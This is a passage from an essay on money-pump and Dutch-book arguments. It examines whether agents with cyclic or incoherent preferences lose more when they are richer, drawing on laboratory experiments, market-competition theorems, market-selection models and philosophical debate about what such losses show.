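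When returns are good, outside money speeds up the exploiter's growth. In the same example, funds rise or fall by 1.2 times the return, so a 10% gain would increase them by 12%. At that rate, the exploiter would take half of $1 billion in 118 rounds instead of 138. But Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to react more strongly to the returns of young funds than to those of established ones, so a newcomer with $1,000 would be especially likely to lose its backing when it needed the money.

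Borrowing may not solve the problem. Bossaerts, Shachat and Xie (2018), in *Arbitrage Opportunities*, ran laboratory markets in an asset whose remaining payments were certain, so anyone who traded at the wrong price gave the other side a sure profit. Letting traders borrow, or sell assets they didn't yet own, did not significantly reduce these opportunities for sure profit. Adding 150% more traders made them smaller but more frequent, while giving every trader 150% more money and assets made them smaller and rarer. This suggests traders' own capital matters more than easy credit. But the experiment can't show what happens when only the victim is rich, because the people making the mistakes became richer along with those who could exploit them.

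### Knowledge and the cost of finding it

An exploiter needs more capital to exploit a richer victim, but not more knowledge. Someone who learns that an investor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can use that fact whether the investor has $6,000 or $6 billion.

The exploiter must, however, know the cycle, roughly how large the margins are, and whether the agent reasons backwards from the end or takes each swap as it comes. It must also know what the agent cares about. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who keeps paying to move from one city to another and back again. This looks like a money pump if they care only about where they live, but if they care about the journeys, they are buying what they want and may stop when they have had enough.

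A commenter in the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out that finding a cycle takes resources. If the search costs more than the exploiter can take before the agent adjusts, the pump isn't worth building. Suppose the search costs $10,000 and the agent stops after ten rounds. Under each of the three rules below, an agent with $6,000 pays $60 in the first round.

| Charge per cycle | Taken from an agent with $6,000 | Taken from an agent with $6 billion | Wealth above which the search pays |
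|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $60 | $600 | $600 | None |
| Wealth elasticity of ½ | $586 | about $600,000 | about $1.7 million |
| 1% of wealth | $574 | $574 million | about $105,000 |

If the charge is fixed, exploiting an agent isn't worth the effort, however rich the agent is. If the charge rises with wealth, an exploiter would lose more than $9,000 on the agent with $6,000, but the agent with $6 billion is an excellent target. Wealth then makes an agent more attractive to exploiters, who will spend money to study a billionaire even though the billionaire may be able to afford any single loss.

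The result depends on search costs rising more slowly with wealth than the charge does. They might rise at least as fast, since a large investor may have advisers, keep its holdings secret and refuse to meet strangers. But it probably also makes many more trades, and each one reveals something about its preferences.

Having little money protects people from exploitation only if their inconsistencies are unusual. If 1,000 people with $6,000 each have the same preference cycle, a single $10,000 search yields $574,000. A company with millions of customers can do this kind of research and apply the results to all of them.

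### Would the agent notice and stop?

One could object that the agent would catch on after a round or two and refuse to trade again. In an interview transcribed in Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein led a student round a cycle of trades involving two bets to see how he would react. Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. The student preferred B but put a higher price on A, a pattern called a preference reversal. Lichtenstein sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and bought B back for 401.

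The student had lost 149 points. He recognised the trick during the second trade and asked how many times they were going to do it, but he couldn't decide what to change. He still preferred to play B and didn't want to lower his price for A below 400, and these preferences made the trick possible.

Different exploiters can still take turns with such an agent. If it stops dealing with each one after three rounds, and each round takes 1% of its remaining wealth, 23 exploiters can together take half of its fortune. They could spread their offers over years and use different goods, so that no two offers looked alike.

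Taking turns works much less well for exploiters who start with little money. An exploiter who starts with $1,000 and gains 10% in each of three rounds makes $331, so taking half of $1 billion would need about 1.5 million of them. To do it with fewer, each would have to pass its winnings on to the next, as a single firm trading under several names could. Each newcomer also has to pay for its own search unless the others share what they know. If the agent repairs its preferences after its first loss, the later exploiters get nothing.

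A participant in the same forum thread describes an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, and sell it cheaply to someone he knew. A few months later he did much the same. His friends apparently liked him because they got things cheaply. This is only an anecdote, and another participant blamed bad budgeting. But the buyers could take turns without planning to, and he could lose no more than the price of a console each time.

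### Money pumps in the laboratory

Several experiments have used money pumps to take real money from people, nearly always by exploiting preference reversals. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched 1,036 articles on these reversals and related inconsistencies. Only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences suffered a loss as a result.

In the earliest of these studies, *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), exploitation cut the average cost of each reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less frequent (they were already uncommon). On these figures, an exploiter could still find reversals but would make less from each one.

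The other experiments found faster learning. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants carry out the losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted. After at most two such transactions, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit on transactions, it fell from 55 to 1 after three. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the share of reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds, and to below 5% after nine. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds.

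People could also apply the lesson to other choices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe how Chu and Chu's participants avoided exploitation in new pairs of bets. Participants in the 2003 study carried the habit over to hypothetical lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In the 2007 study, explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects, although participants lost no money.

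If rich agents learn as fast as these participants, an exploiter has only a few rounds, far too few for reinvestment to matter. To take much of a very large fortune, it would have to charge a large share of it at once.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that the lesson carries over to ordinary markets. In the laboratory, people lose money within minutes of the choices that caused the loss, and the connection is plain. Outside the laboratory, they argue, transparent money pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. Simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, probably protect people from these tricks more than consistent preferences do. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without money pumping, participants' preference reversals did not fade with experience.

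So an exploiter who hides the loss may get many more than three rounds. Mr X loses 0.58% of his wealth in a round. Haghani and White give his asset an annual volatility of 50%, so its price typically moves about 3% in a day and his portfolio about 1.5%. He could easily miss one round's loss among those movements. After 100 rounds, though, he would have lost 44% of his wealth, with the price back where it began.

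### What the absence of observed pumping shows

Arkes and colleagues also looked for cases of people being repeatedly exploited because they had cyclic preferences among three or more options. They found 107 articles on the subject but no such cases. They then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a basic rule of probability, but the bets were hypothetical and nobody tested whether people would keep making the mistake once someone exploited it.

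Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, but warn that this doesn't prove it harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish. Arkes and colleagues also raise the possibility that incoherence and harm are unrelated in many settings. They cite a study of more than 800 people by Berg, Eckel and Johnson, in which those who violated standard consistency conditions earned more on average. That finding counts against the idea that inconsistent people generally do badly, but it is much less relevant to exploitation, which requires another party who knows about the inconsistency and acts on it.

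The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that ordinary people rarely lose large sums to simple, repeated money pumps. But many people could have cyclic preferences and still avoid such losses, because few would have enough money to justify a specialist's cost of finding them. In that case, we could infer little from their safety about the risk to a billionaire with the same preferences.

The absence of pumping would be stronger evidence that an agent isn't exploitable if the agent were very rich, provided that someone had looked. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that an agent is exploitable. If an exploitable person with $6,000 has a 5% chance of attracting an exploiter whom we would hear about, hearing nothing lowers the probability that they are exploitable to 49%. If the chance is 80% for an exploitable agent with $6 billion, hearing nothing lowers the probability to 17%.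 A $6 billion agent with no known exploiter would probably be consistent, quick to learn or careful about the size of its trades.

These percentages are only illustrations, and 80% may be far too high. Rich investors trade privately and may record losses to an exploiter as fees, bad luck or the cost of changing their minds. Researchers would need detailed trading records from very large investors to find such losses. The four experiments that measured the cost of preference reversals used laboratory volunteers.

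## Do competitive markets protect a rich incoherent agent or drain it in proportion to its wealth?

If two exploiters know about the same cycle, neither can charge the most the agent would pay for a swap, because the other can undercut that price. If several deans could each offer the professor all three contracts, the fee for a swap would fall from $20 towards the cost of the paperwork, and he could go round the cycle for almost nothing.

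Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, uses apples to illustrate when competition protects a mistaken buyer. Someone who thinks that an apple will save their life may value one at $10 million, but the mistake costs them nothing, because apples in a competitive market sell at the same price to everyone. If they think that only one farm's apples will save them, that farm is a monopolist and can charge them far more.

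Competition also removes the sure loss from a Dutch book. The agent that assigns probability 0.6 both to rain and to no rain pays a lone exploiter $1.20 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. Competing sellers undercut one another until the pair costs $1, perhaps 50 cents for each bet. The agent still buys both, but it gets its $1 back. More generally, if everyone can buy and sell at the same prices, and those prices offer nobody a certain profit, then no set of trades can guarantee a loss, because the reverse trades would guarantee a profit.

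Mr X, the investor in Haghani and White's story, loses money because only Ping and Pong bid for his shares. A third trader who also knew the price would recover would offer him more than $95.

### A consumer who changes her mind

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a similar result for people whose preferences change over time. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, the stock of goods she starts with for each date. A competitive equilibrium is one where supply equals demand in every market and each person does what seems best to them at the going prices, given their beliefs.

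Laibson's example is a consumer who lives for three days. On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 each half the weight of day 1. On day 2 she gives day 3 only half the weight of day 2, and she doesn't foresee this change. Her utility is the weighted sum of the logarithms of her consumption on each day. Her endowment is 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

On day 1, a monopolist offers her about 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units instead. She accepts because she now wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3 and values the new plan as much as the old one. On day 2 she wants to consume more that day, so the monopolist swaps her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start.

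She has lost about 5.6% of her endowment, which is $334 out of $6,000 if a unit is worth $1,000, and $334 million out of $6 billion if a unit is worth $1 billion. For any power utility curve, the monopolist takes the same share at every level of wealth, though that share depends on γ. If she had constant absolute risk aversion instead, adding the same amount to each day's endowment would not change how many dollars the monopolist takes. The same change of mind can therefore lose her a fixed share of her wealth or a fixed sum, depending on her utility curve.

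In a competitive market, the agent can exchange consumption on one day for the same amount on another. On day 1 she moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, which changes her planned consumption over the three days from 3, 2 and 1 units to 3, 1.5 and 1.5. On day 2 she moves the half unit back and has 3, 2 and 1 again, so she loses nothing at any level of wealth.

In this example, a consumer who foresees her change of mind is safe even from the monopolist. She knows that on day 2 she would undo any extra saving for day 3, so she won't pay for it on day 1.

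The theorem allows the agent to hold any beliefs about her own future behaviour, but it requires her preferences to be time-separable. This means that each date's consumption adds to her utility separately, so how much she enjoys today's meal doesn't depend on yesterday's. The theorem doesn't cover the professor's cyclic preferences, because no utility function represents them at any moment. The claim that competition protects him rests on the simpler argument that rival deans would undercut each other.

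### Fees on every trade

An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), also called *Safety in Markets*, considers transaction costs. Agents in competitive markets are immune to Dutch books when there are no such costs, and adding them makes Dutch books plausible only for agents who misjudge their own future behaviour. If the three-day consumer doesn't foresee her change of mind, she pays to move half a unit to day 3 and pays again to move it back. She won't pay for the first trade if she foresees the change.

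The type of fee determines how the loss varies with wealth. If brokers charge 1% of the amount traded, the consumer with $6,000 moves about $500 each way and pays about $10 in total, while the consumer with $6 billion pays about $10 million. If brokers instead charge a flat $500 per trade, the consumer with $6,000 doesn't make the first trade, because it seems worth at most $174 to her. The consumer with $6 billion makes both trades and pays $1,000, a negligible share of her wealth.

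| Who she trades with | Loss from $6,000 | Loss from $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist | $334 | $334 million |
| Competing traders, no fees | Nothing | Nothing |
| Competing traders, 1% fee | About $10 | About $10 million |
| Competing traders, $500 flat fee | Nothing, since she doesn't trade | $1,000 |

A consumer can also end up worse off without paying fees or losing any of her total endowment. Laibson changes the endowment to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. Competitive trade again leads her to consume 3, 2 and 1, even if she foresees her change of mind. The total is still 6, so nobody has made a Dutch book against her, but by her standards on each of the three days, this pattern is worse than consuming her endowment. By her day 1 standards, it is as bad as cutting her consumption by about 1% every day. For a consumer with $6 billion, that is equivalent to losing about $60 million, although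 no exploiter receives this money.

A binding contract on day 1 could prevent this. Laibson notes that the contract would have to allow for many contingencies and would fail if a third party could help her undo it.

### What safe markets imply about preferences

Laibson describes two arguments for ruling out some preferences. One is that exploitation will weed out inconsistent agents. The other is that self-impoverishing trades are rare, so the preferences that lead to them must be rare too.

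The theorem weakens both arguments. Consumers with changing preferences can trade in competitive markets without going bankrupt, so the absence of Dutch books doesn't show that their preferences are standard. A billionaire whom nobody money-pumps may have consistent preferences, or may trade in markets where rivals undercut each other. Laibson and Yariv do find that non-standard preferences lead to different market outcomes, which gives economists another way to look for such preferences.

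### An agent large enough to move prices

Competitive equilibrium assumes that everyone takes prices as given. An agent with $6 billion can probably do that when it trades the most heavily traded government bonds, but not when it wants to buy most of a small company. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose orders move the price.

A rich agent with cyclic preferences can lose a great deal even if nobody knows about them, because its own orders move prices. Suppose this effect adds 0.01%, or $100, to the cost of a $1 million order, and the percentage rises in proportion to the size of the order. A $1 billion order then costs an extra 10%, or $100 million. If the agent's orders grow in proportion to its wealth, the cost of trading around a cycle grows with the square of its wealth, a wealth elasticity of 2. The agent could reduce this cost by spreading its orders over many days, and real prices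 may well respond less than proportionally to very large orders.

A very rich agent may also want more bets than competing sellers can cover. Suppose the sellers of rain bets have $100 million between them and must set money aside for each bet separately. If they charge 60 cents for each bet per dollar of stake, they can cover a stake of $125 million on the pair. An agent that wants to stake $5 billion would buy everything at that price and lose $25 million, so the sellers have no reason to undercut each other. An agent that wants to stake only $5,000 can buy the pair for $1 per dollar of stake, provided it doesn't have to compete with the larger agent. The larger agent might bargain for a better price because it is the sellers' main customer, but it would first have to realise that the price was bad.

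### Customers who can't compare offers

Competition lowers prices much less when customers misjudge what firms offer. In one model Laibson describes, customers see the value of each firm's product with a random error and buy from the firm that looks best. If the errors follow a normal distribution, going from 10 competitors to 1 million reduces the mark-up over cost by only about two thirds. If all errors within a fixed range are equally likely, the same increase reduces the mark-up by a factor of 100,000.

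The mark-up is proportional to the typical size of the errors. If clients misjudge fund managers by about 1% of their portfolios, and managers can set a separate fee for each client, the mark-up rises in proportion to wealth. If the errors are about the same dollar amount at every level of wealth, the mark-up is a fixed sum.

Hidden fees can also survive competition. Laibson describes banks that charge for add-on services which some customers don't foresee. If an account costs $100 a year to provide and half the customers pay $90 in unexpected fees, competition pushes the advertised price down to $55, at which the banks make no profit. The customers who pay the fees spend $145 and subsidize those who avoid them, who spend $55 plus some effort. A bank that advertises a plain price of $100 attracts hardly anyone, because a customer who learns about the fees does better by staying and avoiding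 them, as long as that takes less than $45 worth of effort.

A $90 fee makes no difference to a billionaire, but a percentage fee might. Laibson cites surveys in which most individual investors said they did not know what fees they were paying on mutual funds.

These customers may have consistent preferences and just lack information. Casino gamblers are closer to the agents in money-pump arguments. Elm Wealth, Haghani and White's firm, describes people who seek risk as perhaps the most common real-world example of a money pump. They accept many small bets at bad odds and eventually lose whatever they have committed to gambling. Their losses therefore grow with their wealth if they commit a share of it rather than a fixed sum.

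### Buying what worked for someone else

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2006), in *Money pumps in the market*, study buyers who look at one person who has already bought a lottery and buy it if that person's experience was good. This rule ignores how likely the good experience was and how bad the alternative could have been.

A seller who deals with such buyers directly can take a share of their wealth. For example, a lottery might pay $1 with 99% probability and otherwise take everything the buyer owns. Almost everyone who has played reports a gain, so almost everyone who asks past players will buy. The average loss is about $59 for a buyer with $6,000 and about $60 million for a buyer with $6 billion.

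Rubinstein and Spiegler show that traders can also exploit this rule in a market by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value. However, the market mechanism limits how much the buyers lose.

Such a limit may arise because most of the money goes to other buyers. Suppose an asset never pays anything. Its creator sells it for $100 to the first of a line of naive buyers, and each buyer sells it to the next for 10% more. Anyone who looks at an earlier buyer sees a gain. If each buyer has $6,000, the last one who can afford the asset pays $5,476 and finds nobody to sell it to. That buyer loses almost everything, but the earlier buyers have gained a total of $5,376. As a group, the buyers have lost only the $100 that went to the creator.

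If each buyer had $6 billion, the price could rise to almost $6 billion before the buyers ran out of money, so the last buyer's loss would grow roughly in proportion to wealth. The buyers as a group would still lose only $100. The creator could take more by buying the asset back and reselling it as the price rose, but would then risk being the last owner.

### Losing to better forecasters

Even when no trade loses money for certain, an agent can steadily lose money to traders with more accurate beliefs, a process economists call market selection. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses which behave as if they were maximising their returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys work on whether the same is true of investors.

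In their main example, two traders bet on a fair coin. One believes the probability of heads is 0.6, and the other believes it is 0.5. Both save the same share of their wealth each round. Because they have logarithmic utility, each divides its savings between bets on heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs, whatever the prices are. The price of a bet that pays $1 if the coin lands heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

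If each trader has $6,000 to bet, heads costs 55 cents and tails 45 cents. The trader who gives heads a probability of 0.6 spends $3,600 on heads and $2,400 on tails, while the other spends $3,000 on each. After heads, the first trader has $6,545 and the second $5,455, a ratio of 1.2. After tails, they have $5,333 and $6,667, a ratio of 0.8.

Each later toss multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 1.2 or 0.8 again. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, and 17 of each multiply it by about a half. The ratio therefore typically halves every 34 bets. The general formula for the rate uses relative entropy, a measure of how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. For this coin it is

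½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

per bet, and ln 2 divided by 0.0204 is 34. Starting wealth does not appear in the formula.

The first trader's beliefs are mistaken but coherent, since 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails add up to 1, so the loss is not guaranteed. This trader has about a 30% chance of being ahead of the other after 34 tosses and about a 3% chance after 340.

The ratio always falls at the same typical rate, but the mistaken trader loses a share of its wealth that depends on how much of the market it owns. The table excludes the traders' spending on consumption.

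| Mistaken trader's starting share of all wealth | Typical share after 34 bets | Typical share after 340 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 9% |

A trader with 1% of all wealth loses about half its fortune in 34 bets, whether that fortune is $6,000 or $6 billion. The loss is proportional to the trader's wealth, and it doesn't require an exploiter who knows anything about the trader. A trader with 99% of all wealth loses only about 1% of its fortune over the same 34 bets, because it largely sets the price itself and the better forecaster has little money to bet against it. A large share of all wealth therefore gives a trader a good deal of protection for a while, whatever its fortune in dollars.

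That protection doesn't last, even if the large trader manipulates prices on purpose. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* models such a trader, for example a large hedge fund. It assumes that traders can bet on every possible outcome, that everyone is equally patient and that the other traders' preferences meet some standard conditions. If the rest of the market makes accurate predictions and the large trader doesn't, the large trader's consumption shrinks towards zero. It uses its influence to get a better price for giving up money in outcomes that it wrongly thinks unlikely, and those outcomes then happen. A trader with an income of its own could always survive by refusing to trade.

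### When inconsistent traders survive

Market selection depends on how traders bet, and traders with incoherent beliefs sometimes bet sensibly. For example, an agent might assign probability 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails for a fair coin. If it divides its money in proportion to these beliefs, it bets half on each outcome, exactly as a trader who correctly assigns 0.5 to each would. It will therefore typically take money from a coherent trader who assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails.

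Blume and Easley point out that markets select among rules for saving and investing, whether or not those rules come from maximising anything. Some rational traders choose portfolios that grow too slowly, and traders with irrational rules can drive them out of the market. Market selection is therefore a poor reason to expect the richest agents to be coherent.

They also describe work by Condie on traders who dislike unknown odds, such as people who prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know. These traders can survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs if the economy as a whole faces no risk, because they can hold a riskless portfolio. If the economy does face risk and the true probabilities lie well inside the range they consider, they either avoid risk and miss the reward for bearing it, or take risks based on overly pessimistic beliefs. In both cases, they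 eventually lose almost all their wealth to the expected-utility maximisers.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study traders who choose how much to save. Blume and Easley show that when an economy's total resources stay within fixed limits and no one could gain without someone else losing, survival depends on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk. In the coin example, the trader who believes 0.6 might save 98% of its wealth each round while the trader who believes 0.5 saves 95%. The extra saving then raises the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's by about 3.1% a round, and the mistaken belief lowers it by about 2%, so the mistaken trader typically ends up with nearly everything. A rich agent that spends little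 of its fortune could outlast better forecasters in the same way.

*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one theorem in the 2006 paper. That theorem concerns when a trader's share of wealth falls to zero if traders are learning and differ in patience. The coin result doesn't depend on it, since that result follows directly from multiplying the ratios.

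Selection can also fail if traders can't bet against each other's mistakes. Blume and Easley (2008) construct an example with one asset. A trader with correct beliefs expects to double their money each period, and an optimist expects to triple it. The optimist saves more, and the correct trader has no way to bet that the optimist is wrong. The correct trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% at date 1 to 2.5% at date 10. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but a very rich agent that holds private companies or land may well own assets that nobody can easily bet against.

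*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) also shows that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible. Kogan and colleagues later found that this effect depends on how much traders' shares of consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are. So other people may still be trading at distorted prices after irrational traders have lost nearly all their money through market selection.

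### How slow selection can be

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who are wrong about how fast the economy will grow. Survival in his model depends on patience, accuracy and relative risk aversion. If everyone has the same preferences, investors with incorrect beliefs cannot survive in the long run, but his calibrations show that their elimination is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong may come to dominate the market.

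The relative-entropy formula gives a sense of the speed. For two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility, one of whom has correct beliefs, the ratio of their wealth falls by about

*δ*²/(2*σ*²)

a year, where *δ* is the other investor's error about the average return and *σ* is the annual volatility. This assumes normally distributed returns and a market in which they can bet on every outcome. With volatility of 20%, an investor who overestimates the average return by 10 percentage points sees the ratio halve about every five and a half years. With an error of 2 points, it takes about 139 years, twice as long as with a money pump that takes 1% a year.

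The rate depends on the square of the error, so small mistakes cost very little. In the coin example, a trader who believes 0.51 instead of 0.6 has one-tenth the error, and the ratio halves about every 3,500 bets instead of every 34. That takes more than nine years at one bet a day, but less than an hour at one bet a second.

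## Does a money pump still show irrationality in an agent that can afford it?

An agent with $6 billion could go through the dean's cycle once a day for a century and lose about $2.2 million, less than 0.04% of its fortune. Whether the pump still shows that its preferences are irrational depends on why the loss matters. On one view, the *cost reading*, cyclic preferences are irrational because they lose the agent money, so a negligible loss weakens the charge. On another, the *defect reading*, the amount doesn't matter because the loss only reveals that the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.

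### Ruin and the definition

Gustafsson's text contains both readings. After the third swap, he writes that the professor's preferences have brought him to ruin, and he infers from this blatant exploitation that, it seems, cyclic preferences must be irrational. The description of ruin fits someone who might run out of money, but not a billionaire who has lost $60.

His definition of a money-pump argument requires only that the agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, so the agent need not be ruined. He later turns this into a principle. If a rational agent knows all the offers in advance, can walk away from them with A, and prefers A to the soured version A−, it will not follow a plan that leaves it with A−. The principle applies whether A− is worse by a cent or by a billion dollars.

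Gustafsson mentions a complaint by Burros, from 1974, that money pumps need only cause negligible losses. He endorses Frederic Schick's reply that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough. (He also has an answer for people who want a large loss, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump.)

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a money pump that needs neither a large payment nor a greedy exploiter. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. Mr Whippee, who wants everyone to have the flavour they like, lets her name any price above zero for the first swap. If she pays one cent a cycle and completes a cycle every second, $6,000 lasts a week and $6 billion lasts about 19,000 years. In either case, each cycle leaves her with the ice cream she started with and a little less money, so Dougherty argues that she is worse off in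 one respect and better off in none.

### The loss as a sign of something else

The defect reading of Dutch books goes back to Ramsey, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Hájek quotes, defended it. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) develops the idea and calls the flaw *divided-mind inconsistency*: giving the same thing two different values at once when deciding what to do.

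An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain values a dollar bill at $1, but will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1. An exploiter sells it the bets for $1.20 and buys back the dollar they return for $1.

Armendt adds that, in the basic argument, letting the exploiter choose the stakes only enlarges tiny losses. This freedom would be strictly necessary only if the argument had to produce a loss of some minimum size. A billionaire may not notice losing 20 cents and may well notice losing $20 million, but the gap between the two prices is 20% of the stake in both cases.

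His accusation of irrationality is also modest. The inconsistency may be minor or arise in a complicated situation, and large rewards for being inconsistent may outweigh it. A wealthy agent can therefore be inconsistent and still do very well.

Two values for one thing are harder to find in a money pump. In his first two swaps, the professor ranks A below C and C below B, which suggests he values A less than B. Yet he then pays to exchange B for A. A defender of cyclic preferences will reply that the first two swaps imply nothing about how A compares with B, and that the professor ranks each pair of contracts in exactly one way.

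Hájek raises a similar problem for Dutch books. People who deny that a set of bets must be worth the sum of its parts will also deny that they have given the same thing two different values. He also suggests that the agent may have failed to notice that two descriptions are logically equivalent, which would be a lack of insight rather than a contradiction. But he allows that ideal rationality might forbid both.

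Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses whether an agent is still irrational when no one is there to exploit it. He quotes David Lewis, who thought that few people go around offering Dutch books and that anyone who saw one coming could refuse to deal. For Lewis, holding two contradictory opinions about the value of a transaction is irrational whether or not it is risky. Levy agrees that an agent can avoid exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. For example, a billionaire who tells an assistant to turn all strangers away is safe from exploitation but still has the same preferences.

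If the defect isn't the loss of money, it should be possible to show it without any payment. Gustafsson tried to do this in 2013 by offering the professor all three contracts at once. Whichever one he picks, he prefers another. As Levy describes this argument, the defect is that the professor's preferences leave him unable to settle on a choice, and exploitability is only an indication of it. His wealth would then be irrelevant, since he pays nothing.

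Levy doesn't think the argument succeeds, because a preference between two options need not determine what someone prefers among three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, because choosing home over mountaineering would seem cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome. Someone without his reasons could pick at random. Levy concludes that neither the usual money pump nor the version without trades shows that cyclic preferences are defective.

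If he is right, the view that a money pump reveals a defect in the agent still depends on the payment, because the evidence that something is wrong with the professor is that he gives up money he wants and gets nothing for it.

### Why the loss may be essential

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) gives the best reason to take the loss seriously. Her example is a choice between three apartments at the same rent.

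| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. A rental agency lets her swap A for B and B for C, and then charges her $25 to swap C for A.

Suppose the agency had charged nothing and stopped at C. The tenant would have an apartment she liked less than A, even though she could have kept A. Thoma thinks few of us would see anything wrong with that, because C is a sensible place to end up. The trades look irrational only when the tenant is back in A with $25 less.

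Thoma argues that preferences between complete outcomes can't explain why an agent may choose C but not "A less $25". Among A, B, C and "A less $25", the agent prefers C to one of the other options and less than two, and the same is true of "A less $25". She infers that no rule based only on such preferences could allow one and forbid the other. We have to appeal to simpler desires, such as the desire for more money.

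That inference is too strong, because Gustafsson discusses a rule that does this. It forbids an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. A beats both "A less $25" and C, the only option that "A less $25" beats, so the rule forbids "A less $25". It allows C because C beats B, and neither of the options that beat C (A and "A less $25") beats B.

Thoma's explanation is still the more natural one. Moving from A to B adds 55 minutes of commuting but gives the tenant more space and a better view, while moving from A to "A less $25" only loses her money.

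She treats the loss as essential but leaves open whether its size matters. She mostly assumes that one round is bad enough, but mentions that Sergio Tenenbaum disagrees and thinks the agent has a problem only if the pumping is repeated. If the problem begins when the agent has lost, say, 1% of its wealth, someone with $6,000 reaches that point in the third round at $25 a round, while someone with $6 billion needs 2.4 million rounds. On Tenenbaum's view, a fixed charge might therefore never make a very rich agent irrational, whereas a 1% charge would do so as quickly as for anyone else.

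Thoma also doubts that avoiding the loss requires acyclic preferences. The tenant could keep her preferences and sometimes act against them, or change them temporarily. Thoma concludes that the argument works only for agents that want stable dispositions to choose. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences temporarily to escape the pump, its original preferences still seem irrational.

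### Losses that will probably never happen

Another argument for the cost reading is that exploiters are rare. The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* raises the question of why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter, and Hájek's example of dying in Venice makes the same point. Suppose an agent with $6 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of ever meeting someone who takes it round one cycle. If the cycle loses it $60, its expected loss is 0.6 cents, which is no reason to change anything. If the cycle loses it 1% of its wealth, the expected loss is $6,000, which may be worth a few hours of thought. So the cost reading excuses rich agents only if the loss per cycle rises slowly enough with wealth.

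Gustafsson answers with the principle that rationality does not depend on luck. If a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in at least one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation, however unlikely the pump is.

This is plausible as a judgement of the preferences themselves. Having an honest dean doesn't make the professor's reasoning any better. But the principle doesn't give him a practical reason to spend time or money on changing his preferences. Gustafsson doesn't claim that it does, and he says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

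A large loss isn't enough to show a defect either. Hájek cites David Christensen's fantasy of a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. The threat of torture would give people an excellent reason to change their beliefs, but it wouldn't show that the beliefs were defective as beliefs. Similarly, a tax on cyclic preferences that took $60 million a year from an agent would give it an excellent reason to change those preferences, but wouldn't show that they were defective as preferences. The pump differs from the tax because the agent causes the loss itself, by choosing what it prefers at each step.

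The defect reading is therefore the better account of what a money pump can show about preferences, but it requires the agent to give up something it would rather have kept. That condition can fail when the agent is very rich.

### A billionaire who still wants every dollar

Suppose an agent has $6 billion, Thoma's preferences over the three apartments, and a use for every extra dollar. It still prefers A to "A less $25", so paying the fee leaves it worse off by its own preferences. On the defect reading, its preferences are as irrational as those of a tenant with $6,000.

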